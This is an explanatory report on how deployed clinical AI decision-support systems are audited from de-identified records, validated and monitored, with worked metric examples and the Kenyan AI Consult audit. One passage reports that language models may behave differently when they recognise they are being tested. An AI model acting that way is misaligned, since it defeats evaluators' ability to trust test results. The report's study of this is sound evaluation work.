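# Auditing deployed AI decision-support systems from fixed, de-identified records

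## What it means to audit a live AI system from a fixed set of records

A decision-support system is software that gives advice, an alert or a risk score about a case to a professional, who then makes the decision. Medicine has used such software since at least the early 1970s. *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the first examples, AAPHelp, which Tim de Dombal's team at the University of Leeds built to diagnose abdominal pain. A clinician filled in a paper form, someone entered the answers into a 4.7-tonne computer, and up to twenty minutes later the program returned a list of possible diagnoses, each with a probability.

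The category is now broad. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, includes alerts and reminders, standard order sets for a given condition, documentation templates and diagnostic support. Some of these products are exempt from regulation as medical devices if, among other conditions, the health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the maker does not intend anyone to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses a medical image remains a device even if the doctor can review the basis for its recommendations.

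A snapshot audit retrospectively evaluates a system that professionals already use. Auditors take a fixed set of real cases from a stated period (the snapshot), retrieve what the system produced at the time (the logged output) and ask experts whether that output was right. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, using three months of consultations from 16 Kenyan clinics where clinicians could ask a language model called AI Consult for advice.

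### Validation, silent trials and monitoring

Before a system goes into use, developers test it on records where the answer is already known. Internal validation uses records from the same population as the training data, for instance by holding some patients back. External validation uses patients from another place, period or setting. The tutorial *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* reports that a model often looks excellent on its development data and does much worse on a separate dataset. It also warns that readers may wrongly take "validated" to mean approved for clinical use.

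Validation runs a model on old records of patients whose clinicians never saw its output. An audit also uses old records, but the clinicians did see the output, and the records can show what they did next. Such audits are scarce. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a meta-analysis of 50 studies, found that 76% relied on retrospective datasets and only 12 studies involved prospective or real-time use. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of 20 studies assessed a system after its implementation.

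A silent trial comes closer to real use. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, define it as integrating an AI system into the systems where it is meant to operate, without affecting patient care. The software receives live inputs and produces live outputs, but nobody treating the patient sees them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in Britain's National Health Service, in which researchers hid the outputs from radiologists and reviewed them afterwards on anonymised data. A hospital can use the silent period to choose alert thresholds and see whether the software fits the workflow, but it cannot learn how clinicians would respond to the outputs. Silent trials also don't always establish whether the outputs were right. *A scoping review of silent trials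 for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical performance metrics, but far fewer verified outputs against the clinical truth on site.

Continuous monitoring means measuring the live system repeatedly as new cases arrive, with no closing date and with rules for when to act. *Validation is not enough* followed four deployed clinical systems for 18 to 24 months, with between 68,000 and 1.24 million outputs per system, and compared the first six months with the rest. How quickly monitoring can detect a fault depends on label lag, the delay between an output and the moment anyone can know whether it was correct. In that study, the lag was typically hours to days for acute-care systems and ran to weeks for diagnostic and imaging systems.

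### The four constraints

A snapshot audit uses closed data, a frozen version of the system, human labels and no identifiable patient information. These four conditions exist for practical reasons, but they all have drawbacks.

Hospital records keep changing as late test results arrive, clinicians amend their notes and new patients come in, and a panel of reviewers may need months to get through a thousand cases. Auditors therefore fix a start and an end date, extract the records once and add nothing afterwards. Everyone then works from the same denominator, a second team can repeat the calculation, and nobody can keep collecting cases until the result looks better. Agweyu and colleagues also count the retrospective design among their study's strengths, because the clinicians were doing ordinary work under ordinary pressure and the observation probably changed their behaviour very little.

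An audit needs a frozen version of the system. Suppose a hospital replaces its model halfway through the audit period. The old version gave harmful advice in 2% of 1,000 cases and the new one in 10% of another 1,000. Auditors who pool the cases will report 6%, a rate that neither version had. To avoid this, the model, its thresholds, its other settings and its prompt (the standing instructions that go to a language model along with the clinical data) must all stay unchanged over the period. Auditors rarely control any of these, so in practice they look for a period without changes or narrow the question. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that the Kenyan clinics added one new prompt in the last month of the audit period and changed nothing else. The audit covered only consultations that used a different prompt. Where no log survives, auditors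 can run the model again on stored inputs, but this measures what the model produces now, which may differ from what the clinician read.

Some outputs can be checked directly, as when a laboratory culture confirms software's prediction of a bacterial infection. No such test exists for several paragraphs of advice about a child's cough, so auditors use adjudication, in which experts review the case and decide whether the output was right, wrong or harmful. Expert review also helps with a problem specific to live systems. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a warning that leads to effective treatment can prevent the event it predicted. Scored against the outcome, that warning looks like a false alarm, so the system appears less accurate the more effectively clinicians act on its warnings. A reviewer with the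 whole record can instead judge whether the warning was reasonable given the facts available at the time. However, the audit then measures agreement with reviewers, who can be wrong.

Reviewers often come from outside the team that treated the patients and don't need to know who the patients are. HIPAA, the US privacy law, restricts the use of protected health information (PHI), which is health information that can be tied to an individual. Data managers therefore de-identify the records, removing or altering details until a record no longer counts as identifying the patient. De-identification lets outside experts and researchers work with real cases without seeing patients' names, but it may also remove facts a reviewer would want, such as exact dates.

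### Turning labelled cases into measures of performance

The arithmetic is short once the cases are labelled. For example, a hypothetical system estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and raises an alert when the estimate reaches 50%. It has assessed 1,000 patients and, for simplicity, gives only three different estimates. A panel has determined which patients had sepsis.

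| System's estimate | Sepsis | No sepsis | All patients | Observed share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (alert) | 80 | 120 | 200 | 40% |
| 10% (no alert) | 15 | 185 | 200 | 7.5% |
| 1% (no alert) | 5 | 595 | 600 | 0.8% |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flagged: 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it did not flag: 780 of 900, or 87%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that were correct: 80 of 200, or 40%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, stress that sensitivity and specificity are calculated from patients grouped by outcome, which nobody knows when the alert appears, whereas PPV is calculated from the alerts, which are what the clinician sees.

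Accuracy is a poor guide here. The system classified 860 of the 1,000 patients correctly (86%), but a system that never raised an alert would have scored 90%.

All of these figures depend on the alert threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It measures discrimination, which is how well the scores rank patients with the condition above patients without it. Pairing every patient who had sepsis with every patient who did not gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs. The AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the patient with sepsis had the higher estimate, with ties counting as half. In the table, the patient with sepsis had the higher estimate in 71,325 pairs, and another 15,350 pairs were ties, so the AUROC is (71,325 + 15,350/2) / 90,000, or about 0.88. A value of 0.5 would mean no ability to discriminate, and 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

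A system can rank patients well and still give them inaccurate probabilities. If every estimate in the table were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay at 0.88, but no patient would reach the threshold and no alert would sound. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies, which the AUROC does not measure. The system's estimates imply 126 cases of sepsis (100 + 20 + 6), but 100 occurred, so the ratio of observed to expected cases is 0.79 and the system overestimates risk. Statisticians often also fit a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the predicted risk and report its slope, along with an intercept estimated with the slope held at 1. A negative intercept means that predictions are too high on average, and a slope below 1 means that they are too close to 0% and 100%. These counts give an intercept of about −0.37 and a slope of about 0.95, so the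 estimates are too high on average but have roughly the right spread. When Van Calster, Collins and colleagues tested ADNEX, a real model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, its AUROC was 0.91, but 23% more malignancies occurred than it had predicted.

Free-text advice fits this scheme less well because it has no score to rank or compare with a threshold. Auditors instead mostly report the share of outputs that the panel rated correct or harmful. This share resembles a PPV because it is calculated only from what the system produced. To measure anything like sensitivity, reviewers would have to write down what the system should have raised in each case.

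### What the audit estimates

A snapshot audit estimates the performance of version *v* of a system on the cases of population *P*, in period *t*, against reference standard *R*. The reference standard is whatever the auditors treat as the right answer, such as a panel's verdict, a laboratory test or a later outcome. Statisticians call the quantity a study sets out to estimate its estimand. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) describes the usual estimand of a validation study as a chosen performance metric of a given model in the validation population. For a live system, it also helps to specify the period and the reference standard, because both can change the result.

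The confidence interval around an audit's result accounts only for chance in which patients were sampled. If a system catches 80 of 100 sepsis cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 71% to 87%. That range does not account for a different *v*, *P*, *t* or *R*, because changing any of them changes the question.

Changing a setting, such as the alert threshold, creates a new version *v* of the system even if the model stays the same. For example, if the hospital lowers the threshold from 50% to 10%, sensitivity rises from 80% to 95%, specificity falls to 66%, and PPV drops from 40% to 24%.

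A change in *P* can do as much damage even if the software stays the same. If the original sepsis system were moved to a clinic where 2% of patients have sepsis instead of 10%, and its sensitivity and specificity held, it would raise about 16 correct alerts and 131 false ones per 1,000 patients, for a PPV of 11%. Sensitivity and specificity may also change, because patient populations differ in more than how common the disease is. In an ovarian cancer study that Van Calster and colleagues discuss in their 2023 paper, every model discriminated better at specialist oncology centres (AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95) than at other hospitals (0.85 to 0.93).

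AAPHelp is again an early example for *t*. Wong and colleagues report that in an evaluation at a Scottish centre, the program's accuracy fell from 78% to 55% over 15 years, which researchers now call drift. One of the original Leeds researchers recalls that clinicians gradually stopped consulting it about obvious cases. If so, *P* was changing along with *t*, and the fall cannot be attributed to the passage of time alone.

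The choice of *R* can matter more than all the rest. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews software that detects inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. One commercial platform had a sensitivity of 92.3% when measured against the consensus of people reading the same image. Its sensitivity was 47.9% against blinded cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan that shows far more of the disease. The comparison covers a family of products, so differences in version or patients may account for part of the gap. Still, someone who read only the first figure would think the software missed about one lesion in thirteen, when it missed about half by the better standard.

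People who work on these systems disagree about how much an answer tied to one *v*, *P*, *t* and *R* is worth. Advocates of audits consider it sound evidence, provided that the auditors state all four and do the work well. Advocates of monitoring reply that the answer starts to go out of date on the day the snapshot closes, and that only continuous measurement is enough. Advocates of trials reject the quantity itself. If a system is an intervention meant to improve patients' health, as *AI as an intervention* argues, then they want to know how patients fare with it compared with similar patients treated without it, and to find out by randomisation. Much of the dispute depends on questions that evidence can help answer. Some concern the audit's data, such as whether the sampled and labelled cases represent the rest, and whether experts can supply the right answer, even once the identifying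 details are gone. Others are how long a frozen model keeps its performance, whether it is still the model in use when the results come out, and whether patients do better when the reviewers approve of the advice.

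## The case for auditing a frozen system on closed records

Most studies of language models in medicine do not use real patient data. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 clinical studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, and 1,048, less than a quarter, used real patient data. How well the models did against humans depended strongly on how realistic the task was.

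Snapshot audits help to fill this gap. An examiner knows the answer to a question and includes the facts needed to reach it, but a clinician typing between patients leaves things out and uses local shorthand. Clinical use has exposed problems that an examiner is unlikely to think of. In the Kenyan audit, Agweyu and colleagues found that AI Consult had expanded "FGC", meaning "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision", and had flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* quotes a clinician who complained that the tool could mistake Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, for an antibiotic.

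A retrospective study also leaves clinicians' behaviour unchanged, and it has a further advantage with language models, which may behave differently when tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that test results may not predict a model's behaviour in deployment if the model recognises the test and acts on it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs that the model had recognised a test roughly 100 to 1,000 times more often in traditional alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, than in ordinary traffic. Logged outputs avoid this problem because the model produced them for clinicians treating patients. However, the finding is about alignment tests and does not show that models give better medical advice when they recognise a test.

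Auditing a frozen system gives a result for one specific version, which is much easier to act on than an average over a year of updates. If, for example, 8% of the advice from one model and prompt is harmful, the clinic can withdraw that combination, or rewrite the prompt and audit again, and it will know which change produced any improvement.

Auditing closed records also doesn't require anyone to take a risk for the study. The Kenyan ethics committee waived informed consent because the auditors would only reuse de-identified data, at minimal risk to patients. The tool had already given its advice, so an audit protects future patients rather than those in the sample.

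An audit also intrudes little on patients' privacy. It needs only one extraction of records, whereas a monitoring programme needs new records for as long as it runs. The Kenyan panel read records from only 4% of the consultations in which clinicians had used the tool. The same approach can work at a much larger scale outside medicine. To predict how new models would behave, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who allow their data to be used to improve models. It automatically removed identifying information beforehand and reported only aggregate findings.

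Finally, a closed set of records lets other people check the work, if they can get the records. OpenAI acknowledges that AI companies usually cannot share private conversations with outside researchers, so the most informative evidence often stays with the company that built the model. The Kenyan auditors partly solved this problem by publishing the panel's ratings and their analysis code, which lets others easily redo the calculations. Redoing the medical judgements would require the patient records, which are available only with ethics approval and the clinic company's agreement.

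### How the Kenyan audit worked

Penda Health, a private company, runs 16 outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe independently but are not physicians. In February 2024 the company added an "AI Consult" button to its electronic records. A clinician who pressed it picked a prompt, which the software sent with de-identified details of the visit to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The reply appeared in a text box, and the clinician could use or ignore it. Nobody had trained the model further on Kenyan patients or connected it to Kenyan guidelines.

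The audit covered 1 July to 30 September 2024. The clinics held 78,366 consultations in those three months, and clinicians used AI Consult in 36,670 of them (46.8%). The audit drew only on consultations that used "comprehensive consult", a prompt for several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests, treatment and gaps in the history or examination.

Most clinicians preferred a different prompt, which returned a single paragraph. According to the usage logs in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, the comprehensive prompt alone accounted for 13.3% of uses in July and 8.6% in September, though clinicians sometimes combined it with others. In interviews, some said they saved the comprehensive prompt for complex cases or for learning. The audit's results therefore describe the tool's longest answers, possibly about harder patients than usual. The more popular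 summaries could have performed better or worse.

The auditors drew a random sample of 1,500 from the eligible consultations, keeping the proportions of five age groups the same as in the full set. This sample was large enough to estimate a rate as low as 2% to within one percentage point. If a patient had opted out of research, the auditors replaced that patient's record with another randomly chosen one. They used 30 records to train the reviewers and dropped one more because it was a routine follow-up visit, which left 1,469.

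Authorised data managers de-identified the records before any reviewer saw them. They ran automated scripts on a copy of the patient database, which Penda keeps separate from the live system, to remove personal identifiers and give each record a study number. Each record contained the patient's symptoms, history, examination, diagnosis, treatment and follow-up, together with everything the software had sent to GPT-4o and the model's full reply. The data stayed on secure servers. Reviewers signed confidentiality agreements and read the records through an online portal.

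Penda's human resources department advertised for reviewers in January 2025, four months after the window closed. It took on 30 practising doctors registered in Kenya from 162 applicants. They attended a half-day workshop and then scored the 30 training records, which four of the study's authors had already scored to set a standard. All 30 doctors passed. At least one of them reviewed each of the 1,469 consultations, and a second doctor independently scored a random tenth.

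The reviewers read the clinician's first note, the advice and the final note, and judged whether the first note contained anything unsafe, whether the advice was sound, and whether the clinician had changed anything because of it. They attributed a change to the tool only if it matched something specific in the advice and departed from the first note. Clinicians sometimes pressed the button more than once, so the 1,469 consultations contained 1,880 replies. The reviewers judged only the first reply in each consultation. If a reply contained potentially harmful advice, Penda's clinical quality team also searched the patient's follow-up records and any incident reports for signs of actual harm.

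### What the reviewers found

The main results reported by Agweyu and colleagues are below. Each percentage is a share of all 1,469 consultations.

| Reviewers' judgement | Consultations | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's first note raised a safety concern | 547 | 37% | 34.8–39.8% |
| Advice fully or mostly matched local guidelines | 1,455 | 99% | 98.4–99.5% |
| Advice contained a hallucination (a fabricated or clinically inaccurate statement) | 50 | 3.4% | 2.5–4.5% |
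| Advice included a potentially harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% | 6.5–9.3% |
| Harmful recommendation appeared in the final note, fully or partly | 67 | 5% | 4–6% |
| Advice removed or reduced a risk in the first note | 118 | 8.0% | 6.7–9.5% |
| Clinician changed nothing because of the advice | 917 | 62% | 59.9–64.9% |

Reviewers judged the potential harm from the clinician's first note to be severe or life-threatening in 137 consultations, or 9%. The most common problem was an inappropriate drug, followed by failure to consider an important alternative diagnosis. Reviewers also judged that 97% of AI Consult's replies entirely or mostly addressed the clinical issues in the note. In one case, a clinician had diagnosed a 25-year-old woman with only a runny nose. AI Consult flagged that her blood results suggested anaemia, possibly from iron deficiency, and the clinician added this to the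 record.

The finding that 37% of notes had a safety concern while 7.8% of replies contained harmful advice doesn't show that the model was safer than the clinicians. The comparison is unfair to the clinicians because they had to question and examine the patient and write everything down, while the model started from their notes. A reply could also be harmless because it added little.

The 99% guideline figure does not measure safety. Only 14 replies failed to match local guidelines at least mostly, but 115 contained a potentially harmful recommendation, so at least 101 of those 115 must have counted as matching. This may be partly because a reply can "mostly" match the guidelines and still include one bad suggestion. A buyer who saw only the guideline figure would not know that about one reply in thirteen contained advice that a doctor considered potentially harmful.

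Of those 115 replies, reviewers considered 37 a major safety concern and 78 a minor one. Inappropriate medication was again the most common fault, appearing in 54 replies, while 37 replies omitted an important possible diagnosis. Penda's team found no patient who had been harmed as a result. This is only partly reassuring, because a patient who got worse and went to a different clinic might not have appeared in the records Penda searched.

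User feedback would have missed most of what the audit found. Between February and the start of October 2024, clinicians rated 31% of the tool's replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. The ratings cover all the prompts and a longer period, so they are not directly comparable with the audit's results. Still, a clinician who could reliably spot bad advice would need the tool less, which is a good reason to pay outside doctors to read the records.

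### Did clinicians prefer the harmful advice?

The most worrying result that Agweyu and colleagues report from the audit is that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the beneficial advice. If clinicians really are more than twice as likely to follow harmful advice as beneficial advice, a more accurate model would only partly solve the problem.

In 67 of the 115 cases (58%) where a reply contained a potentially harmful recommendation, the recommendation entered the final note, fully in 25 cases and partly in 42.

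The 22% is harder to reconstruct. Its numerator is the 118 consultations in which the advice removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's first note. The abstract describes the risk as "fully mitigated" in all 118, but the results section gives 67 fully and 51 partly. The paper describes the denominator as the instances in which the tool gave beneficial advice, but doesn't state how many there were. Dividing 118 by the 547 first notes with a safety concern gives 22%, but those 547 include notes for which the tool offered no useful correction. The paper also counts 362 consultations in which clinicians carried on with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice. Adding these to the 118 gives 480 consultations with useful advice, or an uptake of 25%.

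The difference between 22% and 25% hardly matters. With only 115 harmful replies, the 95% interval around the 58% is about 49% to 67%, far above either figure, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

The definition of uptake is a bigger problem, because it can count an unchanged note as either following the tool or rejecting it. Two clinicians might each prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic and leave their notes unchanged after AI Consult endorses one prescription and objects to the other. The audit could record the first as harmful advice adopted and the second as beneficial advice ignored, even if neither clinician had read the reply.

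There is some evidence that this happened. When the auditors re-examined the 37 major safety concerns, they found that many were judgement calls and that most involved omissions, such as endorsing an incorrect test or treatment already in the clinician's first note. They do not report how many of the 67 adopted recommendations were of this kind. Clinicians made no change in response to 62% of replies, so if endorsements of existing errors were common, this tendency to change nothing could by itself have produced much of the gap.

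This probably does not explain the whole gap. In one of the paper's case summaries, a clinician followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately. The auditors also say one reason good advice went unused is that clinicians lost confidence in the tool after it suggested drugs or tests they could not get in Kenya. A fairer comparison would include only advice, good or bad, that asked the clinician to do something new. The 58% and 22% figures are good evidence that clinicians leave a lot of useful advice unused, but until someone makes that comparison, they are weak evidence that clinicians are drawn to bad advice.

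The raw counts give a different impression from the percentages. Beneficial advice improved 118 notes, and harmful advice appeared in 67. These counts are more relevant than the percentages to whether the notes were better or worse on balance, although a slightly wrong dose and a missed emergency each count once.

### What the auditors concede

Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. It had no control group of similar consultations without the tool, so it cannot show how much AI Consult improved care. Reviewers may also have wrongly attributed some changes to the tool, because a clinician may already have intended to add a diagnosis but not yet typed it when the advice appeared. Clinicians also chose when to press the button, and if they did so mainly for difficult patients, the error rates may not apply to ordinary ones.

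The reviews were subjective, and doctors can disagree about whether a treatment was appropriate, especially when the notes are thin. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major safety concerns. If a more lenient doctor had done that person's reviews, the number of major concerns could have been noticeably lower. The published confidence interval of 1.8% to 3.5% does not account for this.

The audit also covered only three months and one version of the tool. The auditors warn that models change quickly and that users change too. In their data, use of the tool changed even within those three months. In July, it ranged from 29.3% of consultations at one clinic to 53.7% at another, and by September seven of the 16 clinics were above 60%. Meanwhile, the comprehensive prompt's share fell by about a third. The prompt under audit stayed the same, but the clinicians who chose it in September, and the patients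 they chose it for, may have differed from those in July.

Penda then replaced the version under audit with one that gives advice automatically. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an automatic version. Treatment failure occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, and the difference was not significant after adjustment.

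The audit's lack of a control group matters a great deal for the claim that AI Consult improves care, but hardly at all for the claim that 7.8% of its replies contained potentially harmful advice. The second claim needs a fair sample and competent reviewers, and it is useful even if nothing else is known. Misread abbreviations and advice to use unavailable drugs are faults that a developer can try to fix, and a trial that only compared patients' outcomes would not have revealed them. The auditors treat the two kinds of study as complementary and call for controlled trials to establish whether patients benefit.

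### A locked product tested without its users

The Kenyan audit depended on a tool that logged its replies and an operator willing to share them. Researchers without that access can still test a fixed version of a product on old records, but they learn less about how it works in practice.

Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, tested commercial software that looks for 16 kinds of abnormality on CT scans of the chest and abdomen. The developer is IRA LABS, a Moscow company that employs some of the study's authors. The researchers used release v6.1 from January 2024, identical to the one in clinical use, and fixed the decision thresholds at the company's defaults before the test began. They ran it on 229 scans taken in Spanish hospitals in 2020, which the data provider had anonymised and made public.

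Two senior radiologists decided which abnormalities were present on each scan without seeing the software's output. Judging 16 possible findings on each of 229 scans gave 3,664 answers to check the software against. The software got 423 of them wrong (11.5%), with 262 false alarms and 161 misses. The experts thought only 5.4% of the errors were likely to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The software's overall AUROC was 0.88 (95% interval 0.87 to 0.89), and four other radiologists who read the same scans scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

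Because the experts labelled every finding on every scan, a reader can work out how often the software missed something. The abnormalities were present in 1,328 of the 3,664 cases, and the software's sensitivity was 88% and its specificity 89%. The AUROC is the average of the two because the researchers reduced each output to a yes or a no. A reader can't calculate these rates from the Kenyan ratings, because those reviewers had no complete list of what AI Consult should have raised.

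The CT study's overall score hides large differences between findings. The software's AUROC was 0.52 for kidney and urinary stones, barely better than chance. For liver masses it was 0.79, below all four radiologists, who scored between 0.85 and 0.97. Much of the software's overall lead came from findings that depend on measurement, such as a widened pulmonary artery or low bone density in the spine, which the radiologists rarely recorded. That lead therefore doesn't mean that the software reads scans better than a radiologist.

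Both studies used a fixed version, a closed set of de-identified records and expert judges. The CT study is stricter in some respects. Its judges worked without seeing the software's answers, it identifies the product by an exact release number, and its scans are public, so another team with access to that release could repeat the whole test.

However, no doctor used the software's output to treat these patients, because the researchers generated it in 2024 from scans taken four years earlier. The study therefore cannot show whether radiologists would have dismissed the 262 false alarms or relied on the software when it missed a tumour. By the definitions given earlier, it is an external validation of a product already on the market, while the Kenyan study is a true snapshot audit.

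The borrowed scans also make the failures harder to interpret. Nechaev and colleagues suggest that the software did badly on stones because many of the scans used contrast dye, and stones show up best without it. If the hospitals that use the product scan patients for stones without dye, the poor result may hardly affect them. If they use dye, the software could be missing most of their patients' stones. Records from those hospitals would show which is the case.

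## The cases for continuous monitoring and for randomised trials

Even an audit of a hospital's own records covers only a past period, so advocates of continuous monitoring think that anyone relying on the system today needs newer evidence, and will need more in a few months.

The FDA made a similar point in 2025, when it asked the public how to monitor AI devices. Medical Device Network reports that the agency considered retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks useful for establishing a baseline, but not designed to predict how a device behaves in live use. In a Stanford University policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) complain that most monitoring of radiology AI still consists of laborious retrospective reviews of a few hand-labelled cases, which give only a partial view of performance. They want policymakers to consider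 requiring vendors to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment.

Continuous monitoring is uncommon in current practice. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after implementation in 2024, and most of those had no continuous way to detect drift.

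### Signals with and without labels

Accuracy is the most direct thing to monitor. The hospital compares each output with the right answer once it is known, and recalculates sensitivity or PPV every week or month. Label lag limits how quickly this can reveal a fault. If answers take six weeks, a fault that starts today will stay hidden for six weeks, however often the hospital recalculates.

Other signals are available immediately because they need no labels. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested several of them in a simulation of real use, in which researchers ran chest X-rays from two NHS trusts through two AI products.

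One signal came from the inputs. The service turned each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its features, condensed the list with a standard technique (principal component analysis), and measured how unusual the image was with a statistic called Hotelling's *T*²:

*T*² = (*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*)

Here *x* is the new image, *x̄* is the average of a reference set, and *S* is the covariance matrix of that set, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. An image scores highly if a feature is far from average or if two features appear in an unusual combination. Only a small proportion of the X-rays were outliers, and most of those were outliers because of image-quality problems that staff could fix.

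FAMOS also tracked the outputs. If a product suddenly flags 15% of X-rays as abnormal instead of 10%, something has changed, but it may be the patients rather than the product. In the test, the outputs stayed stable for most findings.

Finally, the researchers measured how often the human readers and the software agreed, at ten points over three months. Agreement held steady at one site and rose at the other. In live use, a rise may only mean that the readers have begun to defer to the software.

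None of these signals measures accuracy. A new scanner can make every image look unusual without causing any errors. If a hospital starts treating a disease earlier, the same test results imply a lower risk than before. A model that predicts deterioration would then become less accurate, even though its inputs looked much the same.

Fang and colleagues propose a confidence score for individual cases that doesn't require labels. Five other models, trained to do the same task as the commercial product, analyse the same scan, and the score is the percentage of them that agree with the product. The hospital doesn't need access to the product's inner workings. The researchers tested this on nearly 3,000 imaging studies, where the task was to detect bleeding in the brain. When the product reported a bleed, the accuracy gained from low-agreement warnings outweighed the false alarms, however common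 bleeds were. When it reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, the false alarms often outweighed the benefit.

This method still needs labels at the start to train the five models. It also does worst where radiologists most need help, because the scans the five models got wrong were typically ones that humans also find difficult, such as those with a very subtle bleed.

### Monitoring a pulmonary embolism detector

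Radiology has an advantage over most of medicine because a doctor already writes a report on every scan. If software can extract the findings from those reports, the hospital gets approximate labels with little extra work.

*Monitoring AI Performance After Deployment* (Maehara, 2025) describes a system for monitoring software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A data pipeline collects the detector's outputs and the radiologists' reports. An open-source language model, Llama 3.1 8b, extracts from each report whether the radiologist found a clot. An algorithm compares that finding with the detector's output, and a dashboard lets staff follow the results and open individual cases.

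A study summarised on the website of Aidoc, a company that sells imaging AI, evaluated the same approach on 11,999 scans from April 2023 to June 2024. Clots appeared on 1,285 of them (10.7%). The language model's reading of the report differed from the detector's result on 373 scans (3.1%), and radiologists had to review only those.

In 111 of the 373 disagreements, the detector had flagged a clot and the language model had found none in the report. The system raised an alert for 29 of these because the radiologist had not engaged with the detector's result. Four of the 29 patients turned out to have a clot.

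A snapshot audit would come too late for such patients, whereas a system that catches a missed clot within hours may allow doctors to treat it. But the system found four missed clots in 11,999 scans, about one in 3,000, and 25 of its 29 alerts were false. The method also cannot detect errors that the detector and the radiologist share. If both miss a clot, they agree, and nobody reviews the scan. The same happens if the radiologist believes a false alarm and copies it into the report. A low rate of disagreement therefore does not rule out many shared errors.

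The study was also retrospective. It tested a monitoring system on a closed set of old scans, which is close to what advocates of monitoring criticise auditors for doing. FAMOS used old X-rays too. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how clinical AI fares after development, found that direct evidence for live monitoring is still limited. The strongest operational evidence came from a few studies, mainly in rich countries and weighted towards radiology and other technically mature services.

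### When to raise an alarm

The number of disagreements varies from week to week by chance, so a monitoring programme needs a rule for deciding when a high count reflects more than chance. The usual tool is a control chart. Staff record the measure over a reference period, calculate the range that chance would normally produce, and investigate when a new value falls outside it.

In the pulmonary embolism study, drift meant a disagreement rate above a 95% confidence interval for seven days in a row. A fall of 2–3% in the detector's specificity produced a two- to threefold rise in disagreements, which the system could detect within about three weeks. Disagreements rise this sharply because most patients have no clot. Among the 10,714 scans without one, losing 2–3 percentage points of specificity means 214 to 321 extra false positives, compared with 111 cases in which the detector had flagged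 a clot that the report did not mention.

Any alarm rule trades false alarms against delay. The study's figures give a rate of about 5.7 disagreements a week. If disagreements occur independently at that rate, a hospital that checks its total once a week could expect the following.

| Alarm if weekly disagreements reach | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a 50% rise | Average time to detect a doubling |
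|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 32 weeks | 4 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| 13 | 3.2 years | 11 weeks | 2.8 weeks |

Raising the limit from 11 to 13 nearly eliminates false alarms and delays detection by only about a week if the fault is large. If the fault is small, detection takes two and a half months instead of one. A hospital with a tenth as many scans would have to wait much longer for the same certainty.

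*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* argues that monitoring programmes should explicitly guarantee their rates of false alarms (Type I errors) and missed faults (Type II errors). It describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. Informal checking can also cause false alarms through repeated testing. A hospital that applies an ordinary significance test at the 5% level every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing is wrong.

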